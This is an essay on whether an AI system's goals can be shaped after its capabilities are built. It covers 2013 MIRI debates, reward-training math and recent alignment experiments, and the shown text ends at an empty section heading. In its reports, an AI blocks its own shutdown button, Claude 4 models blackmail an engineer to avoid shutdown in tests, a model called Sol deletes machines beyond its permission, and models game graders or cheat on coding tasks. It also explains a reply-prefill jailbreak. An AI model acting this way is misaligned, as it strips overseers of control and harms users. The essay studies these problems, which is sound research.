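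Amodei tested the idea by asking whether Yudkowsky would put a hypothetical vision system in a Friendly AI. Google would sell the system in ten or twenty years, and it would be about as good as the human visual cortex. It would have learned statistically, like a neural network, and nobody could see exactly what it was doing inside. Yudkowsky said he would use it on some conditions, and his answers about this and other parts show which parts he would accept.

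| Part of the system | Yudkowsky's attitude in 2013 |
|---|---|
| A prover whose proofs are all that matters | Any method will do |
| A vision system with a well-understood learning algorithm, which makes no policy decisions | Basically happy |
| A "soup" of evolving vision programs that nobody understands | Much more nervous |
| A motor-control algorithm that steers the AI's own thinking | Considerably more nervous |
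| Policies that a program mutates, tries in simulation and keeps if they work | Nervous |
| Policies of that kind which also decide how the AI modifies itself | Useful, maybe, after another 50 years of research |

Parts of the system that only form beliefs can be fairly opaque, as long as people understand the learning algorithm. Parts that choose *policies*, or rules for choosing actions, need more care. Parts that change the system itself need the most, because an error there can alter what every later version pursues. Yudkowsky thought nearly all the machine learning of 2013 was fine, including programs that learned policies, as long as nobody used them for self-modification, though he would have worried much more about the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon.

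### Why a wrong goal doesn't correct itself

Steinhardt asked why values should be any more fragile than beliefs. Yudkowsky answered that with beliefs "reality bites back". The imaginary agent that had to choose between deleting some virtual machines and asking first illustrates this. If it wrongly believes that deletion never destroys anyone's work, it will eventually look for a file that isn't there, and it can use the surprise to correct the belief. If a fault instead changes the value it places on lost work from −5 to 0, it will delete the machines and the work will disappear as it predicted, so no surprise will prompt a correction. Yudkowsky's own version was that if you change a tenth of a utility function, nothing in the other nine tenths will make the error obvious.

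Steinhardt reasonably replied that developers could write a *meta-utility function*, a rule by which the system finds out what it should value, for instance by learning what a group of people want. Evidence could then correct a mistake about values as it could any other mistaken belief. He pointed to programs that inferred from an expert's driving which kinds of road the driver preferred. The programmers had fixed the form of the possible preferences in advance, and the types of road were already labelled, but Steinhardt thought programs of the time learned beliefs in much the same way.

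Yudkowsky agreed that people could write a meta-utility function, but he estimated that this was about 10 per cent of the work. The other 90 per cent would go into building the rest of the AI so that the function kept working while the system improved itself. The view depends heavily on this estimate. If it is roughly right, a second team cannot supply good goals later as a small component, because most of the work of supplying them is building the AI in a particular way. He gave the figures offhand, though, and nobody had built a system from which to measure them.

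Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI would form the right concepts by learning to predict the world. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a persistent vegetative state whose family fought in court over her feeding tube. No prediction about her body or her relatives' behaviour would settle whether she was still a person. Steinhardt replied that an AI which had to predict humans would form a concept of what they really want, among perhaps a thousand others, but would have no reason to act on that one. Yudkowsky expected the AI's concept to be closer to "whatever makes humans agree", which includes all the ways of fooling them.

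Amodei suspected that safety and competence would tend to go together, since many potentially dangerous AIs would misunderstand the world too badly to do much damage. Yudkowsky said that was exactly how things had gone for sixty years, but he thought safety required competence and not the reverse.

### Autopilots and patchworks

Muehlhauser compared the problem with designing autopilot software. Autopilot engineers want guarantees about what the system will and won't do, so they choose a different architecture from the one that would take the least design effort. He expected the people racing to build AGI to take the easiest and fastest route instead, which he thought was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms" (a kluge is a clumsy patchwork that works). If the safe route requires a different architecture, a laboratory that takes the fast one can't switch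 near the end without rebuilding much of its system.

Steinhardt disliked the related comparison with a Mars rover, whose engineers can rely on a very restricted environment because there isn't much in space. Muehlhauser agreed and concluded that a superintelligence would need far more work than a rover. Steinhardt agreed, but he thought part of the extra work was to rely less on formal proof and more on statistics, because the world a superintelligence would operate in is too messy to prove theorems about.

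Yudkowsky wanted proofs about the AI's reasoning, such as a proof that each change it made to itself could be expected to improve how it weighs evidence. The evidence itself would stay uncertain. Similarly, chip designers prove that a circuit adds correctly without proving anything about the numbers people will feed it.

The autopilot comparison has another weakness. An aircraft engineer can write down most of what makes a flight safe before starting work. In 2013 nobody could write down the goals that a superintelligence should have, so a team told to "design it in from the start" knew when to do it but not how. Steinhardt didn't reject the comparison with software engineering altogether, though. In notes of a conversation three months later, which MIRI (2014) also published, he suggested that the best way to interest other researchers was to talk about avoiding unacceptable errors in autonomous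 software. Muehlhauser had already drafted something along those lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs".

### How late is too late?

Steinhardt's main objection was that the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can add safety. Building it in from the start requires the least research but much more outreach, presumably because everyone who might build an AGI has to agree to design it that way.

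This changes the question from whether goals can be added late to how much research that would take. Yudkowsky had acknowledged that a technique for adding them late might exist, but he thought it would take a great deal of research. For a system made of policies that control their own modification, he suggested that another fifty years would "maybe" be enough. Today's companies, which set most of a model's goals in post-training, in effect assume that much less research is needed.

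Karnofsky agreed that the problem was extremely hard, which was why he wanted to wait until researchers had more advanced AI to experiment on and to help them. He said they would have a much better chance then than by working from theory alone. In MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky replied that development might go faster than people would like, which could leave no time to use the better tools when they arrived. He was also unsure that anyone could make an AI that was both extremely helpful with these problems and safe. Which of them was right depends on how much time passes between useful AI and dangerous AI, which neither could know in 2013.

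Amodei asked at what point people building a system from 80 modules have to think about its overall goals. He had understood Yudkowsky to mean the very lowest level and couldn't see why. The two were closer on this point than they sounded, because the distinction between beliefs and policies already implies a higher level. Builders can leave goals aside while they make a module that recognises objects, but must consider them once a part chooses actions.

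They still disagreed about whether people could inspect what the assembled system was doing. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that designs a facility to make a protein against malaria. One component, labelled something like "malaria cure efficiency enhancer", is actually a small new AI. The component does help to cure malaria, so the first AI hasn't lied, but its explanation is too hard for anyone to follow.

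Amodei suggested asking the AI to predict what would happen with the component and without it, since the two futures would eventually diverge. Yudkowsky said this would work unless somebody had forbidden the AI to look more than a year ahead. When Steinhardt asked why anyone would do that, Yudkowsky replied that an AI that couldn't make long-term plans would seem safer. The example is contrived, but it shows how two sensible precautions can cancel each other out when different people add them. Yudkowsky also said that if Friendly AI turned out to be easier than he expected, it would be because seeing inside AI systems was easier than he thought.

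### Changed circumstances

Yudkowsky argued that thousands of successful tests would not show that a finished AI system will keep behaving well. If a thousand random draws from a barrel have gone well, the next draw from the same barrel probably will too. But a real-world trial that follows ten thousand simulated ones is not another draw from the same barrel, and a system that has become superintelligent will have options that it lacked in every test.

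Suppose an AI's goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, it can only do this by making them happy, so its programmers conclude that its goal is happiness. When it becomes powerful enough to manufacture smiles directly, it covers the universe with tiny smiling faces.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because an AI that couldn't tell happiness from a smiley face would understand the world too poorly to become that capable. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could tell them apart, but the programmers had misunderstood its goal because they had observed only its behaviour, which fitted both goals until circumstances changed.

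Steinhardt also objected that the world changes all the time, so a system that merely repeats what worked before will fail long before it becomes superintelligent, and any system that lasts must be robust to change. This is a fair point about ability, but an AI could be very good at finding new ways to produce smiles when the old ones stop working, which would make the mistake about its goal worse. The objection does count against the idea that everything changes at once. If systems improve gradually, a milder form of the problem should show up earlier, giving developers a chance to learn from it.

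### A billion changes to itself

Yudkowsky gave his most mathematical argument in a discussion some months before the meeting. In January 2013 Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala argued in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* that a team free to use imperfect, messy methods would beat a team that insisted on a perfect theory, and that somebody should therefore work on imperfect safety measures for messy AGIs. They would rather have a 40 per cent chance of 40 per cent safety than a 10 per cent chance of complete safety, an expected value of 16 per cent against 10.

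Yudkowsky replied that the 40 per cent was imaginary. Suppose an AI rewrites itself n times, and each time there is an independent probability p that the change warps its goals. The probability that the goals survive is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Over the billion modifications he spoke of, the chance of survival is e^(−1000), effectively zero, if p is one in a million, and about 37 per cent if p is one in a billion. A 99 per cent chance requires p to be about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary testing can't establish a failure rate that low, so he wanted something like proof at the core of the system. He thought this might be possible because computer chips are so predictable. The core also has to be sound before the first modification, so the team can't leave it until last.

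The calculation is correct if p stays the same, the errors are independent and nobody repairs them. Otherwise the result can be very different. For example, if p starts at 1 per cent and halves with each change, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however many changes follow. Yudkowsky knew this, and the proofs were meant to break the independence. People might also break it by checking the system between changes and restoring an earlier version if they find an error.

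In the same discussion, a reader suggested several layers of protection, each fallible. Yudkowsky accepted such measures as alarms that might reveal a bad approach early enough for its builders to abandon it. But he expected reckless builders to fix whatever had set off the alarm and declare the AI back on track. He didn't really answer Sotala and Fox's point that even a design that is safe on paper will have errors when people implement it, so it will need some of the same imperfect protections.

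At the October meeting, Yudkowsky used the example of a shutdown button to show why an added rule might not hold. In his example, an AI is trying to build the highest possible stack of red blocks, and shutting down would leave the stack lower. Steinhardt proposed that the AI build as high as it can while following a fixed rule to shut down whenever a certain signal comes on. Yudkowsky asked whether this AI would put its own hand in the way if it saw a person reaching for the button, and Steinhardt agreed that it would. Blocking the button would not break the rule, which covers only what happens after the signal comes on, and the AI's goal would still give it a reason to keep the signal off. Steinhardt thought researchers had to solve several simpler problems before this one, starting with how an AI can represent itself as part of its own environment.

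### "An AGI plus good goals"

People who discussed Friendly AI online in these years sometimes assumed that building a good AGI means solving the same problem as building a dangerous one, and also working out good goals. On this additive model, anyone who builds an AGI of any kind has done part of the work of building a good one.

The opposing view was that a poorly understood AGI is not partial progress towards a good one. On this view, it doesn't help with the theory of how a system should make decisions and how to point it at human values, and it probably doesn't help much with building the system either. Changing an AGI's values isn't enough to make it good, because it also has to interpret those values correctly, and an AGI of some other design wouldn't do so by default. Sotala and Fox's critique used a similar comparison from Yudkowsky, that adding friendliness to an AI not designed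 for it would be like getting Google Maps to play chess with its route-finding algorithm.

The additive model is correct for the chess program, whose scoring routine an engineer can swap. More generally, it works if the builders have a suitable AGI to add the goals to, but getting a suitable one is nearly all of the difficulty. The opposing view goes too far, though, if it implies that other people's AGI work is worthless. As defenders of the additive model pointed out, nearly any AGI would need ways of learning from data and handling probability. Yudkowsky himself was willing to reuse a vision system, and perhaps other parts of a patchwork system.

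There was also a practical argument that it is risky either to work out the goals first or to build the AGI first. A team that works out good goals without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things, and may well finish after somebody else has built an AGI. A team that builds the AGI first may end up with a system that resists being fixed.

### What carries over to trained networks

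Nobody has built the kind of system that MIRI was trying to design. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks were still around but had lost, and Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". Today's language models are neural networks, and companies can't prove much about how these models reason.

The calculation about a billion changes therefore doesn't apply to a model like OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Using such a model doesn't normally alter its parameters. Training alters them a huge number of times, but the company controls the process, can test the results and can go back to an earlier copy. Yudkowsky's worry becomes somewhat more relevant as models do more of the work of building their successors. Even then, the errors will be independent and permanent only if nobody checks each new model properly.

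His distinction between beliefs and policies fits today's models even less well. Pretraining resembles the kind of learning he was happy with, because people understand the algorithm and it rewards good predictions. Reinforcement learning in post-training looks more like the kind that made him nervous, which tries out policies and keeps whatever works. But both adjust the same parameters, so nobody can keep one part of the model rigorous and leave the other opaque. Applied strictly, his rule would require care with the whole model, but a company couldn't use it to decide what to do next.

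The claim that reality corrects beliefs but not values also needs some revision. Post-training does penalise bad behaviour, but the penalty comes from the person or program that grades it. A model that learns to satisfy the grader instead of the user gets no correction when the grader gives a high score to behaviour that doesn't serve the user, much like the AI that produced smiles.

Yudkowsky wrongly expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction until a sudden jump. Language models discuss fairness, consent and the limits of a user's permission quite competently, so Steinhardt's guess that prediction would produce such concepts seems right. That competence doesn't settle his other claim, that nothing would automatically connect these concepts to the system's actions. For example, Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines, even though it could explain afterward that unsaved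 work might be gone.

The argument about changed circumstances has held up best. Developers still judge models largely by their behaviour in the situations they thought to test, and they still put performance ahead of understanding how models achieve it, as Yudkowsky complained in 2013.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case again for modern AIs. They describe these systems as grown rather than crafted, because engineers understand the process that adjusts the parameters but not what the finished parameters do. They argue that an AI's preferences will be related to its training in ways its makers can't foresee. They compare this to humans, whose taste for energy-rich food led them to invent sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. A superintelligence could know exactly what its makers wanted and still not want it. The makers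 would have to get its preferences right before it was powerful enough to escape correction, using methods they could test only on weaker systems.

This version no longer depends on an AI that rewrites its own code, so it describes current systems better. In 2013 the advice was to design an AGI properly before someone else built one badly. Yudkowsky and Soares now think nobody knows how to do that, and they want governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide. MIRI has also turned towards policy and outreach. A reader of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change on the grounds that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time.

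The comparison with evolution probably makes the problem look harder than it is. Evolution couldn't examine humans partway through the process, notice an unwanted taste and change the training. OpenAI can do roughly that with Sol's habit of exceeding its permission, because the habit is visible and the model doesn't prevent retraining. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about an AI whose unwanted habits aren't visible and which does prevent retraining, and success in correcting Sol is only weak evidence about that case.

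## The view that goals can be given to a capable system afterwards

OpenAI is trying to correct a habit in Sol, a model that can already program. Other large AI companies work in roughly the same order, pretraining a model first and shaping its behavior afterwards. If this works, nobody needs the special architecture that Yudkowsky wanted, and Steinhardt was right that people can add safety late if they do enough research.

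Paul Christiano set out the case for working with ordinary systems in November 2016, under the name "prosaic AI alignment". He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI built with methods like those we already have, without any fundamentally new discovery about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent, noting that for thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that required an understanding of how to think.

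Christiano recognized that such a system could be hard to align. He imagined a powerful reinforcement learner that runs a business and receives reward for profit. It might make cheaper widgets than any human firm, but it might also influence government policy and extort its rivals. Profit is easy to turn into a reward, but nobody had a comparable way to reward a system for doing what people want. He knew of several approaches, but none that was ready for a programmer to implement.

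He therefore wanted the research to start immediately. Karnofsky's proposal at the MIRI meeting was closer to leaving the research until late, which is different from giving a system its goals late in its training. Christiano thought that having a prosaic AGI to experiment on might make researchers several times more efficient, but wouldn't take them from having no idea how to proceed to having a solution. He also argued that there was a limit to how much they could gain from knowing the details of the future system. If the most likely design has a 25 per cent chance of being the right one, researchers can assume it and will waste their effort three times out of four, so knowing the design in advance would make their work at most four times as productive.

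Some researchers at MIRI thought aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that to show this they would have to rule out every possible method, and that no argument so far came close to doing so. If it was infeasible, people needed to find out early, because they would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he adds that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible, so he is inclined to think AI safety problems are reasonably likely to be easy. This pattern is weak support for his view if nobody can state the safety problem precisely enough to prove anything about it.

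Christiano also aims for less than MIRI does. According to AI Impacts, success for MIRI means guaranteeing that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. Christiano only wants to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when building them. So they disagree about how hard the problem is partly because they disagree about what would solve it.

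### What reward training changes

A company that trains a model with rewards often penalises it for drifting too far from the model it started as. Without the penalty, training can push the model towards odd text that happens to score well. For any given request, training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × Σ new(y) × ln(new(y) / old(y))

Here y is a possible answer, old(y) is the probability that the original model gives it, and new(y) is the probability after training. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero if the two models behave identically and is larger the more their behavior differs. β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference.

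At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. For that to hold, reward(y) − β × ln(new(y) / old(y)) must have the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives

new(y) ∝ old(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means that you compute the right-hand side for each answer and then scale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a coding agent can't find the machines it has permission to delete. The original model guesses 80 per cent of the time and asks the user 20 per cent of the time. Graders give 0 for guessing and 1 for asking, and β is 0.5. Guessing then has a weight of 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8, and asking has a weight of 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.28, gives 0.35 and 0.65, so the trained model asks about 65 per cent of the time. Training it to ask every time would earn more reward, but reward minus penalty would be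 about 0.20, the same as for leaving the model unchanged, compared with 0.41 at the optimum. A smaller β allows a bigger change, and at β = 0.1 the model would ask more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

No reward can produce a better answer that the original model never gives, such as backing up every machine before asking, because training multiplies the answer's old probability, which is zero. Real language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but the practical limit is similar because this kind of training learns from answers that the model produces. If the model backs everything up once in a billion attempts, ten thousand attempts will almost certainly not include an example for the graders to reward.

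This supports the idea that pretraining supplies a range of possible behaviour and rewards then select from it. But by selecting among steps a model can already do, rewards can make it able, for practical purposes, to do something it couldn't do before. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it will complete the solution about 12 per cent of the time.

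The formula also doesn't determine why the model asks. It may ask because it has come to protect users' files, or because asking works in situations that resemble the graded ones. Christiano agreed in a later discussion that reward training need not produce a system that tries to get reward, only one that gets a lot of it under training conditions. Goal control requires more, since the behaviour also has to continue under other conditions.

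### Does post-training add ability?

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 1,000 examples, and it followed instructions well. Their paper, *LIMA* ("less is more for alignment"), proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, building a system's capabilities and deciding how it behaves would be nearly separate stages, and the second would take little training. But the hypothesis concerns format, and a system could use the same format to advise people honestly or to swindle them.

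The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rejects the hypothesis because post-training now changes much more than style. For example, models learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which affects what they get right. The book still favours a related view, which it calls the elicitation theory, that post-training draws out potential the pretrained model already has. As an example, it describes a model whose second version had new post-training but largely the same pretraining, and whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

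Whether that counts as new ability depends on what "already has" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures this by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can call on a pretrained model. The length includes any prompt, training examples or extra parameters, but not the model itself. If a very short program is enough, the model must have contained most of what the task required.

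Some of the programs were tiny compared with the terabytes of data used in pretraining. Without help, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of 545 characters of plain text, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. A slightly shorter program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard score for English-to-French translation.

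Gaining the last few points took a much longer program. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, performance in mathematics kept improving until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After the model's normal post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, and the best score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent. The developers had included the training problems for this test in post-training, which may explain part of the gain.

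These results support a weaker form of the hypothesis. Pretraining makes strong performance possible, and often very little information is needed to bring out much of it. But finding even a program of a few hundred characters could take a lot of work, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the search that produced it.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) used a narrower test, in which only the model's final layer could change. This reproduced the effects of alignment training on safety and toxic language, but fell short in mathematics and in answering factual questions truthfully. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that adjusting the final layer is an inefficient way to draw out what a model knows, so the shortfall doesn't show that the mathematical ability was missing. Their objection doesn't affect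 the safety result, which suggests that safe conduct was easier to add and perhaps more superficial.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that whether training uses imitation or reinforcement learning, which is how researchers often frame this dispute, matters less than whether it expands what the model can reach or makes behaviour it can already reach more likely. Imitation can expand the model's reach if the examples are good enough to show it something it wouldn't have produced. If a strong penalty keeps the trained model close to the original, reinforcement learning may only make already reachable behaviour more likely, as the reweighting formula implies.

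One way to tell whether training gave a model a new ability or made an existing one more reliable is to give the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, it has a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 300 tries. A trained model that solves the same problem at the first attempt is more reliable, but by this test it hasn't gained a new ability. It is still more capable for a user who needs one correct answer and can't check 300. Likewise, a coding agent that reliably deletes the right machines is more capable for its user than one that does so once in every 300 tries.

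An AI system keeps gaining capabilities during post-training, while a company adjusts the system's goals. This is compatible with the view that goals can be given later, but "later" then means while capabilities are still growing, through rewards that act on the same parameters.

### Safety in the first few words

If good conduct comes last and takes so little information, it may not go very deep. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the probabilities that models with and without safety training gave to each successive *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a reply. The probabilities differed mostly in the first few tokens, because safety training had mainly taught the models to open with a refusal. A model without safety training became about as safe as one with it in ordinary tests when the researchers made refusal openings more likely.

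The weakness appears when something prevents the refusal. Some services let users write the beginning of the model's reply. If a user asks for something dangerous and starts the reply with "Sure, here are the steps", the model has to continue from an agreement to help. Its training covered how to open a reply, but here the user has already written the opening.

The reweighting formula suggests why this happens. If graders give every harmful reply the same low reward, the formula lowers all their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. Suppose that after writing "Sure, here are the steps", the original model would refuse once in a thousand times. With a reward of 1 for refusing, 0 for continuing and β = 0.5, training raises this to about 7 in a thousand. The model could refuse nearly every dangerous request and still almost never refuse once it has begun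 to comply.

The model can still recognise the danger later on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through a reply, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A simple linear test could then distinguish harmful from harmless content using the model's internal state at that marker. The test worked throughout the reply, but the distinction was much harder to detect in the ordinary words the model was generating. This is much like the gap Steinhardt described in 2013 between having a concept and acting on it.

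Developers can change where the training takes effect. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still treats the shallowness of current safety training as established, has a model assess the conversation and record a decision before it replies. The effect of training was then spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded once the answer began. With only late training, this method removes the dependence on a refusal in the opening words, but the answer still depends on the decision being right. The experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that goals added late must be shallow than against the idea that they tend to be.

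### Teaching good conduct before post-training

Post-training can also be shallow in that it covers only some situations. In fictional tests, models from Anthropic's Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the tests the model acted on its own with tools. Where its safety training gave no guidance, the model seemed to fall back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test, it behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

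This suggests adding better stories to the pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tried this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. In one version, about 1 per cent of the material was synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved well. In another, the AIs behaved badly. A third version had most discussion of AI removed.

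The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in several thousand short scenarios, such as deciding whether to make a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. They had written the synthetic documents to match some of these scenarios but not others.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
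|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a far larger effect than the bad ones, and it carried over to scenarios that they didn't cover. The effect also lasted through post-training. When all the models had received the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with good stories chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary one. The drawback was a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average scores on seven tests of ability, though some of that could be chance because there was only one run of each version.

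A developer could get most of the benefit of these stories without giving a system its goals early, by starting with a pretrained model that already had its abilities. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on the stories only at the very end, in an extra billion tokens after midtraining. After post-training, that model chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time, against 13.2 per cent for the model trained on about ten times as many stories, spread throughout its training.

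The tests were also simple. A model that picks the good option of two might still behave badly during a long task, and these models were too weak to be tested on one. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of good stories, another on the same amount of bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training in mathematics, programming and question-answering, but no safety training.

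On multiple-choice questions like the original ones, the copies came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, both the good and the bad stories mostly helped, with little consistent difference between them. In tests where the models had to act, such as programming tasks that they could complete only by cheating, all three had about the same average results. OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. That would fit an odd result from the smaller models, where the version with bad stories behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one.

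Kutasov and colleagues got more encouraging results at Anthropic. They trained pretrained models on stories of AIs acting well and documents about the company's written principles for Claude. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. The rewards may explain why OpenAI's result was different. Anthropic's reinforcement learning in that experiment targeted harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers and working code. This is a guess, because the two companies also used different documents and tests.

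### Whether early or late training wins

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow a Charter, which shares the work out fairly and never mentions cost, or pick the cheapest crews. The largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive. In tests where the fair choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time.

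They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the Charter. After this training, the model followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time. The same number of opposing examples had a smaller effect on a model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers, reducing how often it chose profit from 92 per cent to 46 per cent.

Early documents also compensated only partly for gaps in the later examples. When those examples demonstrated only five of the Charter's seven clauses, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. When rewards replaced the examples, the documents lost most of their influence. Some models that reasoned before answering quoted the Charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

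This looks inconsistent with earlier work. A 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, cited in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), found that further training quickly erases behaviour learned in post-training, while behaviour from pretraining lasts much better. Both findings could be true if behaviour from pretraining persists when later training has no bearing on the choice, but gives way when even a few later examples show the model a different choice. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in an invented world, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the reversal.

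On balance, the evidence favours late goal control over early. The early documents helped most when later training agreed with them or left a choice open, and they worked almost as well at the end of pretraining as throughout it. Late training can also improve behaviour in situations unlike its examples. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advised users about the users' own ethical dilemmas. When the model faced dilemmas itself, its rate of misbehaviour fell from 22 to roughly 1 per cent. Training it on tens of millions of tokens of refusals in situations much like the test had lowered the rate only to 15 per cent, although adding good reasons to the refusals lowered it much further. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial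 traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour in areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

These experiments show that a developer can wait until a standard network is capable before choosing how it behaves, at least if people can observe the behaviour and the system doesn't resist retraining. They don't test Yudkowsky's proposal, because they all changed what the network learned from and left its design alone.

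The same evidence suggests that goals given late are easy to lose. If 164 examples can reverse what 190 million tokens established, later training for some other purpose might reverse a goal by accident, for instance by rewarding a coding agent for finishing tasks whether or not it had permission. Conversation alone might not reveal the change. The dispatcher that had switched to pursuing profit still explained the Charter when asked, and endorsed it about as often as the dispatcher that still followed it.

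## The view that goal control and capability are one research problem

Some people who build AI doubt that making a system capable and controlling its goals are separate jobs, even though a company may do one after the other, pretraining a model and then shaping its behaviour. They think researchers learn to control goals mainly by working with more capable systems, and that doing what people want is part of what makes a system good.

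### Learning by building

Ben Goertzel has been trying to build AGI since the 1990s. In 2008 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, helped fund his open-source project OpenCog, and for a while he held the title of director of research at the institute. In October 2010, after he and the institute had drifted apart, he wrote an essay against what he called its "Scary Idea". The idea was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design proved to be safe will very probably end the human race.

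Goertzel doubted that the problem was "most effectively addressed by theory alone". He wanted people to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. That work would produce a theory of both, and humanity could then decide whether to go on to superintelligence.

Ben Goertzel doubted that a practical AGI could be proved safe, for two main reasons. A proof that an AGI will keep to its goal needs a precise statement of the goal, and nobody knew how to turn "be good to humans" into one. People mostly grasp human values through practice and empathy, so he expected an AGI to learn them best by dealing with people, which gives no guarantees. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system on realistic computers would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably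 safe, but it needed far too much computing power to run.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, added an argument about timing. The same ideas about AGI will produce slower progress on today's computers than on those of ten years' time. Researchers should therefore start early, while each advance comes slowly enough for them to study it and revise their theories. This assumes that starting early doesn't speed up what follows. Goertzel and Pitt themselves expected more money to flow into AGI once it showed exciting practical abilities, so a successful early start might use up the slow years it was meant to exploit. (They expected some of the money to go to ethics.)

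Goertzel also separated goals from abilities more than his slogan of "co-advancement" suggests. The 2012 paper says that research on its nine proposals could proceed largely separately from any particular AGI design. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he says that in his practical work he defines intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", which strictly separates the goal from the methods. But he felt that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal, and that an intelligent system free to revise its goals would be unlikely to end up with it. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this.

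Goertzel makes a stronger claim in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He grants that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could in theory have arbitrarily stupid values, but says that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. He notes that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that we can influence how language models behave by training them, which hints that they can learn values.

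Goertzel's example of language models works against him. If training can push a model towards good or bad conduct, as it did with the dispatchers that followed either a fair Charter or profit, then the model's intelligence doesn't determine its values. His comparison with reptiles is also weak, because mammals might owe their emotional warmth to their long history of raising young. Goertzel is less certain in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate that Shapira published. He calls the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading", but says he has tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would converge on compassion and hasn't quite managed it.

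### Two quantities or one?

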